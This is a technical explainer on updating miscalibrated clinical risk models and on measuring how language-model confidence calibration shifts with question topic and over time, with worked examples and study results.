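The intercept shift changes only the intercept. The slope adjustment multiplies all the other coefficients by about 0.745, so the couples keep the same ranking by predicted chance of a birth. Re-estimation lets each coefficient change separately. It removes the apparent advantage of ICSI, and male infertility now raises the predicted chance of a birth instead of lowering it.

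Sometimes a visible error needs no repair. *Broad external validation of a multivariable risk prediction model for gastrointestinal malignancy* found that a cancer model was well calibrated up to a predicted risk of about 17%, but a prediction of 30% corresponded to an observed risk of around 20%. About 92% of patients had predictions below 17.5%. The others would count as very high-risk at any cut-off under consideration, so correcting their predictions would not reclassify them.

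### An intercept correction for EuroSCORE

By the end of its record in Britain and Ireland, EuroSCORE predicted an average mortality of 7.6% when 2.8% of patients died. The difference in log-odds gives an approximate intercept correction:

logit(0.028) − logit(0.076) = −3.55 − (−2.50) = −1.05

Subtracting 1.05 from the log-odds multiplies the odds by 0.35. A patient's predicted risk of 10% (odds of 0.111) becomes about 3.7% (odds of 0.039).

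This is an approximation because the log-odds of an average risk differ from the average of the patients' log-odds. The proper method fits the calibration intercept to individual patients' predictions and outcomes, which gives the shift that makes the corrected predictions add up to the observed number of events.

For the hospital model, the correct shift was −0.554 when everyone's odds fell by 43%. Calculating the shift from the average prediction (10.0%) and the event rate (6.4%) would give only −0.48 and leave the total prediction 6% too high. This method always underestimates the shift when it is the same for everyone and their risks vary. EuroSCORE's predictions therefore probably needed a downward shift of more than 1.05.

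Two corrections can match the same new average and still give different individual predictions. A hospital could instead multiply every EuroSCORE probability by 2.8/7.6. That also turns 10% into 3.7%, but it turns 50% into 18%, whereas the intercept correction gives 26%. Tasche discusses this problem in lending, where a bank may have an estimate of the new default rate but no outcomes for individual borrowers. Without those outcomes, the choice between the two formulas depends on an assumption about what kind of shift has happened. Multiplying probabilities can also push them above 100% when risk rises.

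Even the properly fitted intercept would have left errors in EuroSCORE, because it corrects only the average risk, and the risk of surgery on the thoracic aorta fell more than other risks did.

### Why a larger repair can do harm

Ma and colleagues measured the harm done by estimating too many parameters from too little data. They built their score on a 2015 survey and applied it unchanged to four later surveys. Its AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860 and its calibration slope between 0.99 and 1.01, but it overestimated the average risk in three of the four. They then repaired the score using random samples of students from each new survey and tested the results on other students, repeating the process 50 times.

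The table gives the results with 1,000 students, of whom about 80 to 115 reported an attempt. The last three columns show how often each repair gave an intercept within 0.10 of zero and a slope between 0.90 and 1.10.

| Survey | Intercept error, unchanged score | Median error after intercept shift | Intercept shift | Intercept and slope | Re-estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.266 | 0.041 | 88% | 84% | 22% |
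| 2019 | 0.115 | 0.050 | 80% | 76% | 54% |
| 2021 | 0.030 | 0.055 | 84% | 72% | 68% |
| 2023 | 0.148 | 0.055 | 76% | 66% | 70% |

The intercept shift succeeded most often in every survey. The slope was already right, so estimating it again only added noise. With 250 students, re-estimation lowered the AUROC by about 0.04, and the intercept shift gave a better Brier score and AUROC than re-estimation in all 50 repetitions for every survey. Stronger penalties on large coefficients did not eliminate the difference.

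In 2021 the unchanged score was already well calibrated, and repairing it raised the typical error from 0.030 to 0.055. An intercept fitted to 1,000 outcomes with 100 events has a standard error of about 0.11 for a model that discriminates well. On average, correcting the intercept makes calibration worse if the error it is meant to remove is smaller than that standard error. In the simulations in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, updated models also ended up further from perfect calibration than the unchanged model when the event rate stayed constant.

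These results favour small repairs partly because the score's slope had not changed. They come from anonymous surveys in which students reported past attempts, so they don't show how well the score would predict future attempts.

*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* reports a more severe failure in its test of quarterly updates to a model predicting death within a year of a lung transplant. Each quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths, and re-estimation had to fit 15 parameters to that data.

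| Strategy | Outcomes used | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | None | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Shift the intercept | One quarter | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Adjust intercept and slope | One quarter | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Re-estimate | One quarter | 0.570 | 0.02 |
| Re-estimate | Eight quarters | 0.602 | 0.76 |

A slope of 0.02 means the re-estimated predictions were far too extreme. With eight quarters of data, or about 480 deaths, re-estimation did only about as well as shifting the intercept.

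The study probably overstates the benefit of frequent updates because it updated the model with one quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's. A real hospital could not update that quickly, since it would have to wait a year to learn which patients had survived.

### A change of level or a change of structure

If everyone's risk falls, the model's predictions become too high, and shifting the intercept corrects them. A change in how much each predictor matters may require re-estimating the model. In *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of change in 25,344 admissions to 34 intensive care units in and around Silesia, in southern Poland, between 2010 and 2020.

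They split the admissions into five consecutive periods of equal size and tested whether the link between each of 48 patient characteristics and death had changed. It had changed for 22 of them. Circulatory failure on admission multiplied the odds of death by 2.99 in the first period and 4.80 in the last. High blood pressure was associated with lower odds of death in the first period (odds ratio 0.85) and slightly higher odds in the last (1.12).

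Despite that list, the model did not seem to need new weights. When Liberski and colleagues fitted a model to the earlier periods and applied it to the next one, its AUROC was between 0.752 and 0.795 and its calibration slope between 0.99 and 1.19. The clear failure was in the level of predicted risk. In the final period, the model predicted a mortality of 44.4% when 40.5% of patients died, and its calibration intercept was −0.204.

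This is because each of the 48 tests covered one characteristic on its own, so its result also depended on the mix of patients in intensive care. The share of patients with recorded high blood pressure rose from 37.5% to 61.1%, so patients with that diagnosis became a less selected group. After adjustment for the other characteristics and the hospital unit, only six of the 22 changes remained. A team should therefore test the whole model's slope and ranking before concluding from changes in individual predictors that the structure has failed.

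The Silesian test was fairly easy because Liberski and colleagues refitted the model before each new period, so it never predicted more than one period ahead. The number of units contributing data also fell from 29 to 15, and the lower mortality at the end may partly reflect which units remained.

Van Calster and colleagues describe an example in which structure had clearly changed, though between places rather than over time. A model of coronary artery disease was developed at 18 European and American centres, where 31% of patients had the disease, compared with 44% in Innsbruck. Correcting for the base rate alone would have raised every patient's log-odds by 0.56. But the model already overestimated risk in Innsbruck, with an intercept of −1.04, so this correction would have made its calibration worse. Its slope was also 0.63. Re-estimating the coefficients from 4,888 patients improved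 calibration.

### Letting a test choose the repair

Analysts can use a statistical test to decide how far up the ladder to go. The closed testing procedure of Vergouwe and colleagues, which *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* extends to outcomes with more than two categories, compares simple repairs with full re-estimation. Its measure of fit is the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to what actually happened. For a yes-or-no outcome and a model with q predictors, it works as follows:

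1. Re-estimate the model on the new data and compare its fit with that of the original. If the improvement is not significant, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare the re-estimated model with the original after an intercept shift. If re-estimation is not significantly better, shift the intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare it with the original after an adjustment of intercept and slope. If re-estimation is not significantly better, adjust both. If it is, re-estimate.

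Suppose a model has eight predictors, and its log-likelihood on new data is −560 as it stands, −548 with a new intercept and −542 with the intercept and all eight coefficients re-estimated. The test statistic is twice the difference between a version's log-likelihood and that of the fully re-estimated model. For the original model it is 36, well above the 5% limit of 16.9 for nine estimated numbers, so the model needs some repair. For the version with a new intercept it is 12, below the limit of 15.5 for the eight coefficients, so the procedure stops there and selects the new intercept.

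Because every later step depends on a significant result in step 1, a single use of the procedure has only about a 5% chance of updating an adequate model. If a team runs it every quarter, false alarms accumulate, as with any repeated test. Step 1 also tests for every kind of change at once, which makes it less sensitive to the most common kind, a pure change of level. With eight predictors, it needs about twice as many outcomes to detect such a change as a test of the intercept alone.

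In the lung-transplant study, the procedure halved the number of updates from 24 to 12, but the final calibration slope was 0.12. It had chosen re-estimation five times based on about 60 deaths. With updates every six months, it made five in total, and the slope was 0.75. The test's 5% limits assume a large sample, so the procedure doesn't protect against updating on too little data.

Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019), in *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, developed an alternative that also works for models without coefficients to test, such as random forests. It weighs the accuracy of each candidate repair against its simplicity and allows for the uncertainty of a small sample. In simulations it generally made these choices:

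| Change in the simulated population | Recommended repair |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| Different mix of patients | None, or a modest recalibration |
| Different outcome rate | Intercept shift |
| Different links between predictors and outcome | Re-estimation |

The results match the theory of what each kind of shift damages, and the chosen repairs calibrated the models at least as well as more complex repairs did. On real hospital admissions, when the update sample was small, the method sometimes recommended a simpler repair than later performance suggested was best. Closed testing erred toward more complex repairs. Choosing too simple a repair is usually the easier mistake to correct, since a team can make a larger repair once more outcomes arrive.

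### Updating on evidence or on a schedule

A hospital can combine this method with a drift detector, which signals when to update and selects the recent cases to use. *Maintaining a National Acute Kidney Injury Risk Prediction Model* (Davis, Brown and colleagues, 2022) compared this surveillance-based approach with annual retraining. The model predicted kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation, and the comparison covered 90,295 procedures on US veterans in the six years after the model was developed.

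| Strategy | Updates | O:E ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No update | None | 0.75 (0.74 to 0.77) |
| Annual retraining | 5 retrainings | 0.94 (0.92 to 0.96) |
| Surveillance | 1 retraining, 2 recalibrations | 1.01 (0.99 to 1.03) |

Surveillance gave better average calibration than scheduled updating, with fewer and smaller changes. One likely reason is that scheduled updates always rely on past data. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) points out that if an event rate changes steadily over a five-year window of training data, the model will be calibrated to the middle of the window. Such a model is two and a half years out of date at launch.

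The practical gain over annual retraining was smaller than the ratios suggest. The veterans' health system used the model to compare its 18 regions, and the original model made most of them look better than expected. Both updating strategies corrected this. With either one, 16 regions performed as expected and two performed increasingly worse than expected.

A model built on newer data can be worse calibrated than an older one. Ma and colleagues also built a new score on each survey and applied it to the next. On the 2019 survey, the newer score was better calibrated than the 2015 score, with an intercept of 0.04 instead of −0.12. On the 2021 survey it was worse (0.13 against 0.03), and on the 2023 survey there was little difference. Reported attempts had fallen in 2017 and then risen, so the most recent survey was not always the most similar to the next one.

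### Platt scaling, isotonic regression and temperature scaling

Machine-learning engineers use the same repairs under other names. Platt scaling adjusts the intercept and slope. When its input is a predicted log-odds, it uses the formula that the statistician David Cox proposed in 1958. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* (Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, 2021) describes Cox's method as the most prominent method of recalibration.

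Isotonic regression is flexible enough to follow a bend that Platt scaling would miss, but with few outcomes it can produce probabilities of 0 and 1, as it did for six of the ten clinic patients. A single opposite outcome at one of those probabilities would make the log loss infinite.

Temperature scaling divides every log-odds value by a number T, so it adjusts the slope and leaves the intercept at zero. A prediction of 50% has log-odds of zero, so it stays at 50% for any T. If the odds of an event fall by 43% for everyone, that prediction should drop to 36%, but temperature scaling cannot make that change.

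The other predictions move, but to the wrong values. The table shows the results of both methods on the hospital model after everyone's odds have fallen, with T set to 0.81, the value that gives the best log loss.

| Group | Original prediction | True risk | Intercept shift | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| Medium | 20% | 12.6% | 12.6% | 15.3% |
| High | 40% | 27.7% | 27.7% | 37.7% |
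| Expected events | 3,000 | 1,922 | 1,922 | 2,253 |

After temperature scaling, the model still predicts 17% too many events, and it now underestimates the risk of the low group. Temperature scaling suits a system that is overconfident in both directions but whose 50% predictions are about right. An intercept shift also requires estimating only one number, and it is the better fit when the base rate has changed.

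A team that acts at a single threshold may not need to correct predictions across the whole range. Mishra and colleagues prove that a model has the highest net benefit of all its recalibrated versions exactly when it is calibrated at that threshold. They propose a version of Cox's method that gives more weight to cases near the threshold, such as the 7.5% risk of cardiovascular disease at which American guidelines recommended statins. The weighted method's estimates are noisier because it makes less use of distant cases. It is also a poor choice if doctors tell patients their predicted risk, because predictions far from the threshold may still be wrong.

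### Faults that recalibration hides or cannot reach

Recalibration can conceal a broken input. Jenkins and colleagues cite research in which changes to how staff measured a predictor caused miscalibration in nine real cases. In the hospital example with the faulty laboratory feed, an intercept shift of +0.25 makes the predicted and observed totals agree, so an alarm based on the O:E ratio stops. But the model still predicts a risk of only about 5% for the high-risk patients whom the feed has made look low-risk. If an engineer later repairs the feed without removing the correction, the model will predict about 3,600 events when 3,000 happen. A team should check for missing, delayed or redefined inputs before it recalibrates, and record all corrections so that it can undo them.

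Restoring the average can also make a subgroup's predictions worse. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for each of 9,000 men and 1,000 women, and 660 men and 140 women have the event. Lowering every prediction to 8% would match the overall event rate but move the women's predictions further from their actual rate of 14%.

| | Events | Predicted before | O:E before | Predicted after | O:E after |
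|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 660 | 900 | 0.73 | 720 | 0.92 |
| Women | 140 | 100 | 1.40 | 80 | 1.75 |
| All | 800 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 800 | 1.00 |

The intercept shift gives a perfect overall ratio by lowering everyone's predicted risk to 8%, although the women's was already too low. In their ten-year study of veterans' surgery, Davis and colleagues found that population-wide updates sometimes narrowed and sometimes widened the gaps between groups. Separate intercepts for men and women would solve the problem in the table, and 140 events are enough to estimate the women's intercept to within about 0.18 in log-odds. Smaller groups may have too few events for their own correction.

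Finally, no repair that preserves the order of the predictions can restore lost ranking. At the hospital, the true risk became 30% in the medium-risk group and 25% in the high-risk group, but the model still ranked the high-risk group higher. Isotonic regression would merge the two groups and give both 28%. This tie raises the AUROC slightly, from 0.746 to 0.750, but reaching the best possible 0.754 requires re-estimating the model to reverse the order. If every predictor has weakened equally, re-estimation will not help either, and the team needs new inputs.

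## Checking the confidence of language models as questions and facts change

Recalibration adjusts a reported probability. A hospital model reports one for each patient, but a language model produces text, so its operator has to choose how to obtain a confidence figure and how to decide whether an answer was right. The measured calibration depends on both choices. Even if they stay the same, it can change because users ask about different subjects or because time passes. Most of the evidence concerns changes of subject, and it can't be used to infer how calibration changes over time.

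### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each one. Multiplying these probabilities would penalise long answers, so analysts usually take their geometric mean. An answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95 scores (0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95)^(1/3), or 0.88. This score measures how probable the wording is, not whether the answer is true, and a model that could phrase a correct answer in ten ways may give each phrasing a low probability. When a model reasons at length before it answers, a score for the whole output also mostly reflects the reasoning, which has far more tokens than the answer.

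The operator can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works even if the provider hides the model's token probabilities, but the replies are coarse. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on one test, 91% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% from models trained to reason before answering. Coarse figures produce many ties, which can lower the AUROC.

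Agreement between samples can also provide a confidence score. The operator asks the model the same question many times and uses the share of the other answers that match the first as the score. Each sample requires the model to generate a full answer.

A separate estimator can also learn to predict whether an answer is right. It usually learns from labelled examples, but Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, devised a cheap version that needs no labels:

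1. For each practice question, generate two answers and record whether they agree.
2. On half of the questions, train a simple regression to predict agreement from the language model's internal state at the end of its first answer.
3. On the other half, use isotonic regression to convert those predictions into observed rates of agreement.
4. In use, generate one answer and report the converted prediction.

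A single comparison is weak evidence about any one question. But its expected value is the true rate of agreement, so averaging the comparisons over many questions with similar scores gives the right rate for that group.

Zollo and colleagues compared these sources on 36 pairings of nine reasoning models with five sets of maths and general-knowledge questions.

| Source of confidence | Responses needed per question | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
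|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 1 | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Stated percentage | 2 | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Agreement between samples | about 100 | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| Estimator trained on agreement | 1 | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
| Estimator trained on correctness | 1 | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

Agreement across samples ranked answers best by a wide margin, and the estimator trained on correctness was the best calibrated. But agreement can mislead when facts change, because a model that names an abolished Vietnamese province in all 100 samples still gets a perfect agreement score.

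The rule for marking answers matters as much as the source. A program can compare the final number of a maths problem with the answer key, but free text needs a looser test. Zollo and colleagues counted two free-text answers as the same if a smaller language model judged that each implied the other. Other benchmarks count an answer as correct only if it matches the key character for character, which marks some correct answers wrong and makes the model look more overconfident than it is.

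### Post-training can raise accuracy and damage calibration

Companies first train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and converse. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared both versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The table shows their average results, with confidence taken from the token probabilities of the four options.

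| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Post-trained, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Post-trained, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Accuracy rose by almost five points while the calibration error more than tripled. Google's smallest Gemma model went from 49% to 58% correct, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 to 0.42. An operator who tracked only accuracy would have seen only an improvement. The comparison is between two versions of the same model, not successive commercial releases, but a new release can also involve new post-training, so each one needs a new calibration check.

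The way an operator asks for confidence can also change how confident a model appears. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model the same answer twice, once as its own reply and once as the user's suggestion. On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer when it was shown as their own, depending on whether they expressed confidence as a token probability, a percentage or a phrase such as "somewhat high". For GPT-5.2, a proprietary OpenAI model, the difference was 8 to 22 points. When the models rated all four options of a question as their own replies, their confidence added up to between 198% and 315%, although only one option could be right.

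Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence, so it is a useful and easy correction. But this also means that editing the confidence prompt can look like drift in a model that has not changed.

### The hard-easy effect

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, using an analysis plan registered in advance. Across all the question sets, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Their confidence was far too high on hard questions and often too low on easy ones. Psychologists have long known of this hard-easy effect in people. It arises because confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder.

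The researchers wrote a test called LifeEval that varies only the difficulty of the question. The model is given a person's sex and current age, predicts their age at death, and states the chance that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true chance comes from American life tables. The models overestimated their chance of success with a margin of one year (34.2% stated, 9.6% true) and underestimated it with a margin of 20 years (80.5% stated, 92.0% true).

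These errors can cancel out. The five reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence and 54.2% success over the whole test, so an O:E ratio would have shown almost nothing wrong. When the best achievable chance of success fell by 10 points, overconfidence rose by about 7 points in the chat models but only about 2 in the reasoning models. Current models may therefore show a weaker effect, but an operator would have to measure it.

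Because of the hard-easy effect, a language model's calibration depends on how hard its users' questions are. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers a week at 90% confidence, and is right on 92% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones. If the share of hard questions rises from 20% to 60%, the number of correct answers falls from 856 to 728 a week.

| | At launch | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 800, of which 736 right | 400, of which 368 right |
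| Hard questions | 200, of which 120 right | 600, of which 360 right |
| Accuracy at 90% confidence | 85.6% | 72.8% |
| Overconfidence | 4.4 points | 17.2 points |

The mix of questions has changed, but the model and its accuracy on each kind of question have not. This is covariate shift, which van Amsterdam proved does not harm calibration if the model gives the right probability for every input. Here 90% is wrong for both kinds. Recalibrating at launch, so that the assistant reports 85.6%, would still leave it 12.8 points too confident after the change. Reporting 92% for easy questions and 60% for hard ones would stay calibrated, if the system can tell them apart.

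### Moving a calibrator to a new subject

Zollo and colleagues tested what happens when the practice questions come from a different dataset than the live ones. The uncorrected token probabilities are a useful control because they don't use the practice questions, so they should not change. The table gives the ECE.

| Confidence | Maths, same dataset | Maths, other dataset | General knowledge, same dataset | General knowledge, other dataset |
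|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, uncorrected | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Token probabilities, recalibrated | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Estimator trained on agreement | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |

For maths, recalibration more than halved the calibration error when it was fitted on matching questions, but increased the error when the questions didn't match. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two answers, so apart from ties the ranking was the same in both cases. With mismatched questions, discrimination held but calibration failed because of the correction rather than the underlying signal. Afrin and Shihab found the same danger when they fitted Platt scaling for automated judges on one subject and applied it to another.

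In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) studied guardrails, which are filters that flag harmful or manipulative messages to an AI system. Privacy rules may forbid staff from reading live messages, so the researchers trained estimators on other, labelled data to predict whether a guardrail's decision was right. They tested each estimator on a dataset it had not seen, and repeated this for 13 datasets. The best calibrated of 15 pairings of estimator and guardrail still had an ECE of 0.206, with an AUROC of 0.781.

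Faulkner and colleagues describe the AUROCs as high, but they ranged from 0.55 to 0.78, and the lowest is close to chance. The better estimators were still useful for ranking. An operator who accepted only the highest-scoring decisions could keep 24% to 36% of all decisions, depending on the guardrail, with at most 10% of those wrong, compared with 33% to 44% without filtering. This shows that a score can rank decisions usefully even when its probabilities are unreliable. However, the main results include no matching figures for familiar datasets, so they don't show whether calibration had fallen further than discrimination.

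Training the language model itself to report better confidence doesn't remove the problem. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two models on maths problems, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 30 billion. Each model stated its confidence before reasoning and again after answering. Training rewarded the first figure for being close to the share of attempts that solved the problem, and scored the second against whether that particular answer was right. The table uses the second figure. GPQA contains difficult science questions, TriviaQA contains general knowledge questions, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions that both models nearly always got wrong.

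| Test | 7B accuracy | 7B ECE | 7B AUROC | 30B accuracy | 30B ECE | 30B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, as in training | 78% | 0.028 | 0.806 | 82% | 0.022 | 0.797 |
| GPQA | 38% | 0.093 | 0.585 | 58% | 0.025 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 0.082 | 0.809 | 57% | 0.111 | 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.296 | 0.669 | 5% | 0.399 | 0.673 |

Calibration and ranking did not fail in a consistent order across these datasets. On TriviaQA, the larger model's calibration error (ECE) rose fivefold, while its ranking of answers by confidence (AUROC) improved. On GPQA, its ranking got worse while its calibration error hardly changed, though GPQA has only 198 questions and the drop in AUROC is less than two standard errors. Both failed on SimpleQA, where an ECE of 0.399 at 5% accuracy means the larger model's average confidence was between 35% and 45%.

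A change of subject also disrupts systems that use a fixed confidence cut-off, such as those that send every answer below it to a person. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) set cut-offs meant to catch a chosen share of wrong answers to TriviaQA questions. For one trained estimator, used with GPT-4o-mini, the share caught missed its target by 5 points on average when the cut-off came from other TriviaQA questions, and by 29 points when it came from maths problems. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers differ in meaning, missed by 6 points with the TriviaQA cut-off and 5 with the maths one. The effect of changing subject therefore depends heavily on the method, and a team can test for it before launch by setting the cut-off on one subject and trying it on another.

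### How the mix of tasks changes the AUROC

The AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one, including answers from different tasks. A change in the mix of tasks can therefore raise or lower the AUROC even if nothing changes within any task.

Suppose a model answers trivia and maths questions and gets half of each right. Its confidence is 0.3 for right trivia answers and 0.2 for wrong ones, and 0.8 for right maths answers and 0.7 for wrong ones. Within each task, every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. Across tasks, a right trivia answer has lower confidence than a wrong maths answer. If 90% of questions are maths, 82% of the pairs of a right and a wrong answer come from a single task and are in order. Half of the other 18% are also in order, so the pooled AUROC is 0.91. If the questions are split equally between the two tasks, the pooled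 AUROC is 0.75.

A second score might put 80% of pairs in the right order whatever the mix of tasks. The first score does better within each task and when maths dominates, but the second does better when the tasks have equal shares.

Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, looked for such reversals in 11,019 saved answers from the language model Stable LM 2 12B to four sets of questions. They compared 35 confidence scores in pairs. In 239 pairs, one score performed better on all four sets, but in 66 of those pairs the other score performed better on some mix of the sets. Converting each score to its rank within its own question set, using separate data, removed all 66 reversals.

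Many of the reversals depended on how the benchmark had marked the answers. In one pair of scores, the first beat the second by at least 0.087 on every task but trailed it by 0.123 in an unfavourable mix of tasks. When the researchers re-marked the same answers under different rules, the first score led by 0.216 in the same mix. In a second experiment, on an image classifier, no such reversals occurred, and every score that beat another on all four families of image damage also beat it in any mix of them.

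The study compared two scores on a fixed set of answers and did not follow one score over time, but the trivia example shows that the same arithmetic applies to a single score on a dashboard. Reporting AUROC within each task avoids the problem. A team that ranks answers from all tasks in a single queue also needs the pooled AUROC, and should show each task's share of the answers beside it.

### What changes as time passes

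Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained small language models on web text from single years and tested each one on text from other years. They used the log score for next-token prediction to measure how much worse each model did than one trained on text from the test year. The gap grew with the number of years between training and test, and it grew faster when the test text was newer than the training text, as it is for every deployed model. A worse log score can reflect poorer calibration, poorer discrimination or both, and the study did not separate them.

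Newer questions can be harder or easier than older ones. When Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, scores fell as the material got newer on a test of matching scientific citations, but rose on questions about news from 2007 to 2020. In both cases, recent results best predicted the next year's. Across 19 open models and 12 datasets, predicting the next year's score from the latest year alone cut the error by about a third compared with using the average of all past years.

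User prompts also change. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) examined 192 shifts in real prompts between periods, user groups and regions, and found an average performance loss of 73%. That average covers all three kinds of shift, so it does not measure the effect of time alone. The loss was particularly common between user groups and regions, and it was correlated with drift in prompts over time.

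Models differ greatly in how they respond to questions about events after their training data ends. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about dated news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for sudden drops in the quality of the answers. For events after the last drop, Gemma 3 4B declined to answer about 13% of questions, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99%. The prompt told the models not to speculate and to admit when they didn't know, so refusals may be rarer in ordinary use. If a dashboard left out refusals, its accuracy and calibration figures for these later events would cover about 87% of the questions put to Gemma but only 1% of those put to GPT-4o.

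Training data does not end on one clear date either. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, Pęzik and colleagues found the drop in September 2023, ten months before the date OpenAI declared. For Claude Sonnet 4, they found one drop in February 2023 and a larger one in December 2024.

Changed facts are a bigger problem than unknown ones because the model has an answer and no sign that it is out of date. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers, and then the facts behind 100 of them change, regardless of how confident the model was. Any of those 100 answers that were right are now wrong.

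| Confidence | Answers | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | 760 | 684 |
| 55% | 200 | 110 | 99 |
| All | 1,000 | 870 | 783 |

Average confidence stays at 87% while accuracy falls to 78.3%. The AUROC also falls, from 0.78 to 0.67, because the model now gives many wrong answers with high confidence. It is realistic to assume that facts change regardless of the model's confidence, since Elbadry and colleagues found that existing signals identified outdated facts little better than chance. With only 100 outcomes, the calibration gap would be about three standard errors and the drop in AUROC about two, so the team would probably notice the calibration failure first, although both happened on the same day.

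### The prediction-market study

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, come closest to testing probabilities across time. They gave six models 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, and asked for a probability for each one without letting the models search for information. The early questions were settled by the end of 2024, and the late ones on or after 30 June 2025.

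| Model | End of training data | Brier score, early | Brier score, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | October 2023 | 0.264 | 0.234 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | October 2023 | 0.231 | 0.210 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | 0.211 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 0.196 | 0.186 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.211 | 0.192 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | January 2026 | 0.220 | 0.189 |

Every model scored better on the late questions, even though it should have known less about them. Li and colleagues treat both periods as later than the training data of Alibaba's two Qwen models, so knowledge of the outcomes can't account for those models' improvement. Polymarket's records start in 2021, and some early questions may have been settled before October 2023, but that would have made the early questions easier for Qwen. The late questions themselves must have differed from the early ones.

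One difference was the base rate. An appendix splits the Brier score for one of the Opus models into reliability, resolution and uncertainty, but the paper does not say which model it is. The last row is calculated from the others.

| Part | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
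| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |
| Skill against the base rate | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The uncertainty term, which reflects the base rate, fell by 0.018. This drop is larger than the Opus model's entire improvement in Brier score and equals nearly all of Qwen 32B's 0.021 improvement. So relative to the base rate, the Opus model did slightly worse on the late questions.

The mix of topics may have mattered too. Opus 4.1 scored 0.123 on late weather questions and 0.205 on late sport questions. Moving a fifth of all questions from sport to weather would improve its score by 0.016 with no change in the model.

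In the decomposition, calibration improved and discrimination declined, the reverse of the usual hospital pattern. This is weak evidence about which fails first, because the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap on both terms. The model may also have memorized the outcomes of some early questions. If so, the higher early discrimination partly reflects memory, and the decline doesn't show that the model became worse at forecasting.

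Li and colleagues separated the periods at a single date chosen to suit the earliest Claude training cutoff, but the late questions are new to every model only if that date is no earlier than the latest cutoff. Three of the four Claude models have training data that ends after 30 June 2025. For Sonnet 4.6, at least 480 of the 1,152 late questions were settled before the model's training data ended. Sonnet 4.6 also failed to give a usable probability for about 700 of the 3,000 questions, and the questions it did answer may not be typical.

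A more robust finding is that the models' errors became more alike. The average correlation between two models' squared errors rose from 0.42 on early questions to 0.62 on late ones, and from 0.53 to 0.75 among the Claude models. Agreement between several models is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct for recent events than for older ones.

None of these language model studies logged the confidence and outcomes of one unchanged model month after month, as the hospital studies did. The language model studies give good reasons to expect calibration to change, but they do not directly show that it fails before discrimination does over time.

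### Three streams of questions

A team can collect this evidence on its own system by keeping three streams of questions and scoring each one separately.

The fixed stream is a set of questions whose answers don't change, such as arithmetic and settled history. The team runs it every week with the same settings and compares each answer with the previous week's. A change beyond the usual variation between runs suggests that the system changed, for example through a model update, an edited prompt or a new way of asking for confidence. The set has to stay private to keep it out of later models' training data. Because its answers don't change, it cannot detect outdated knowledge.

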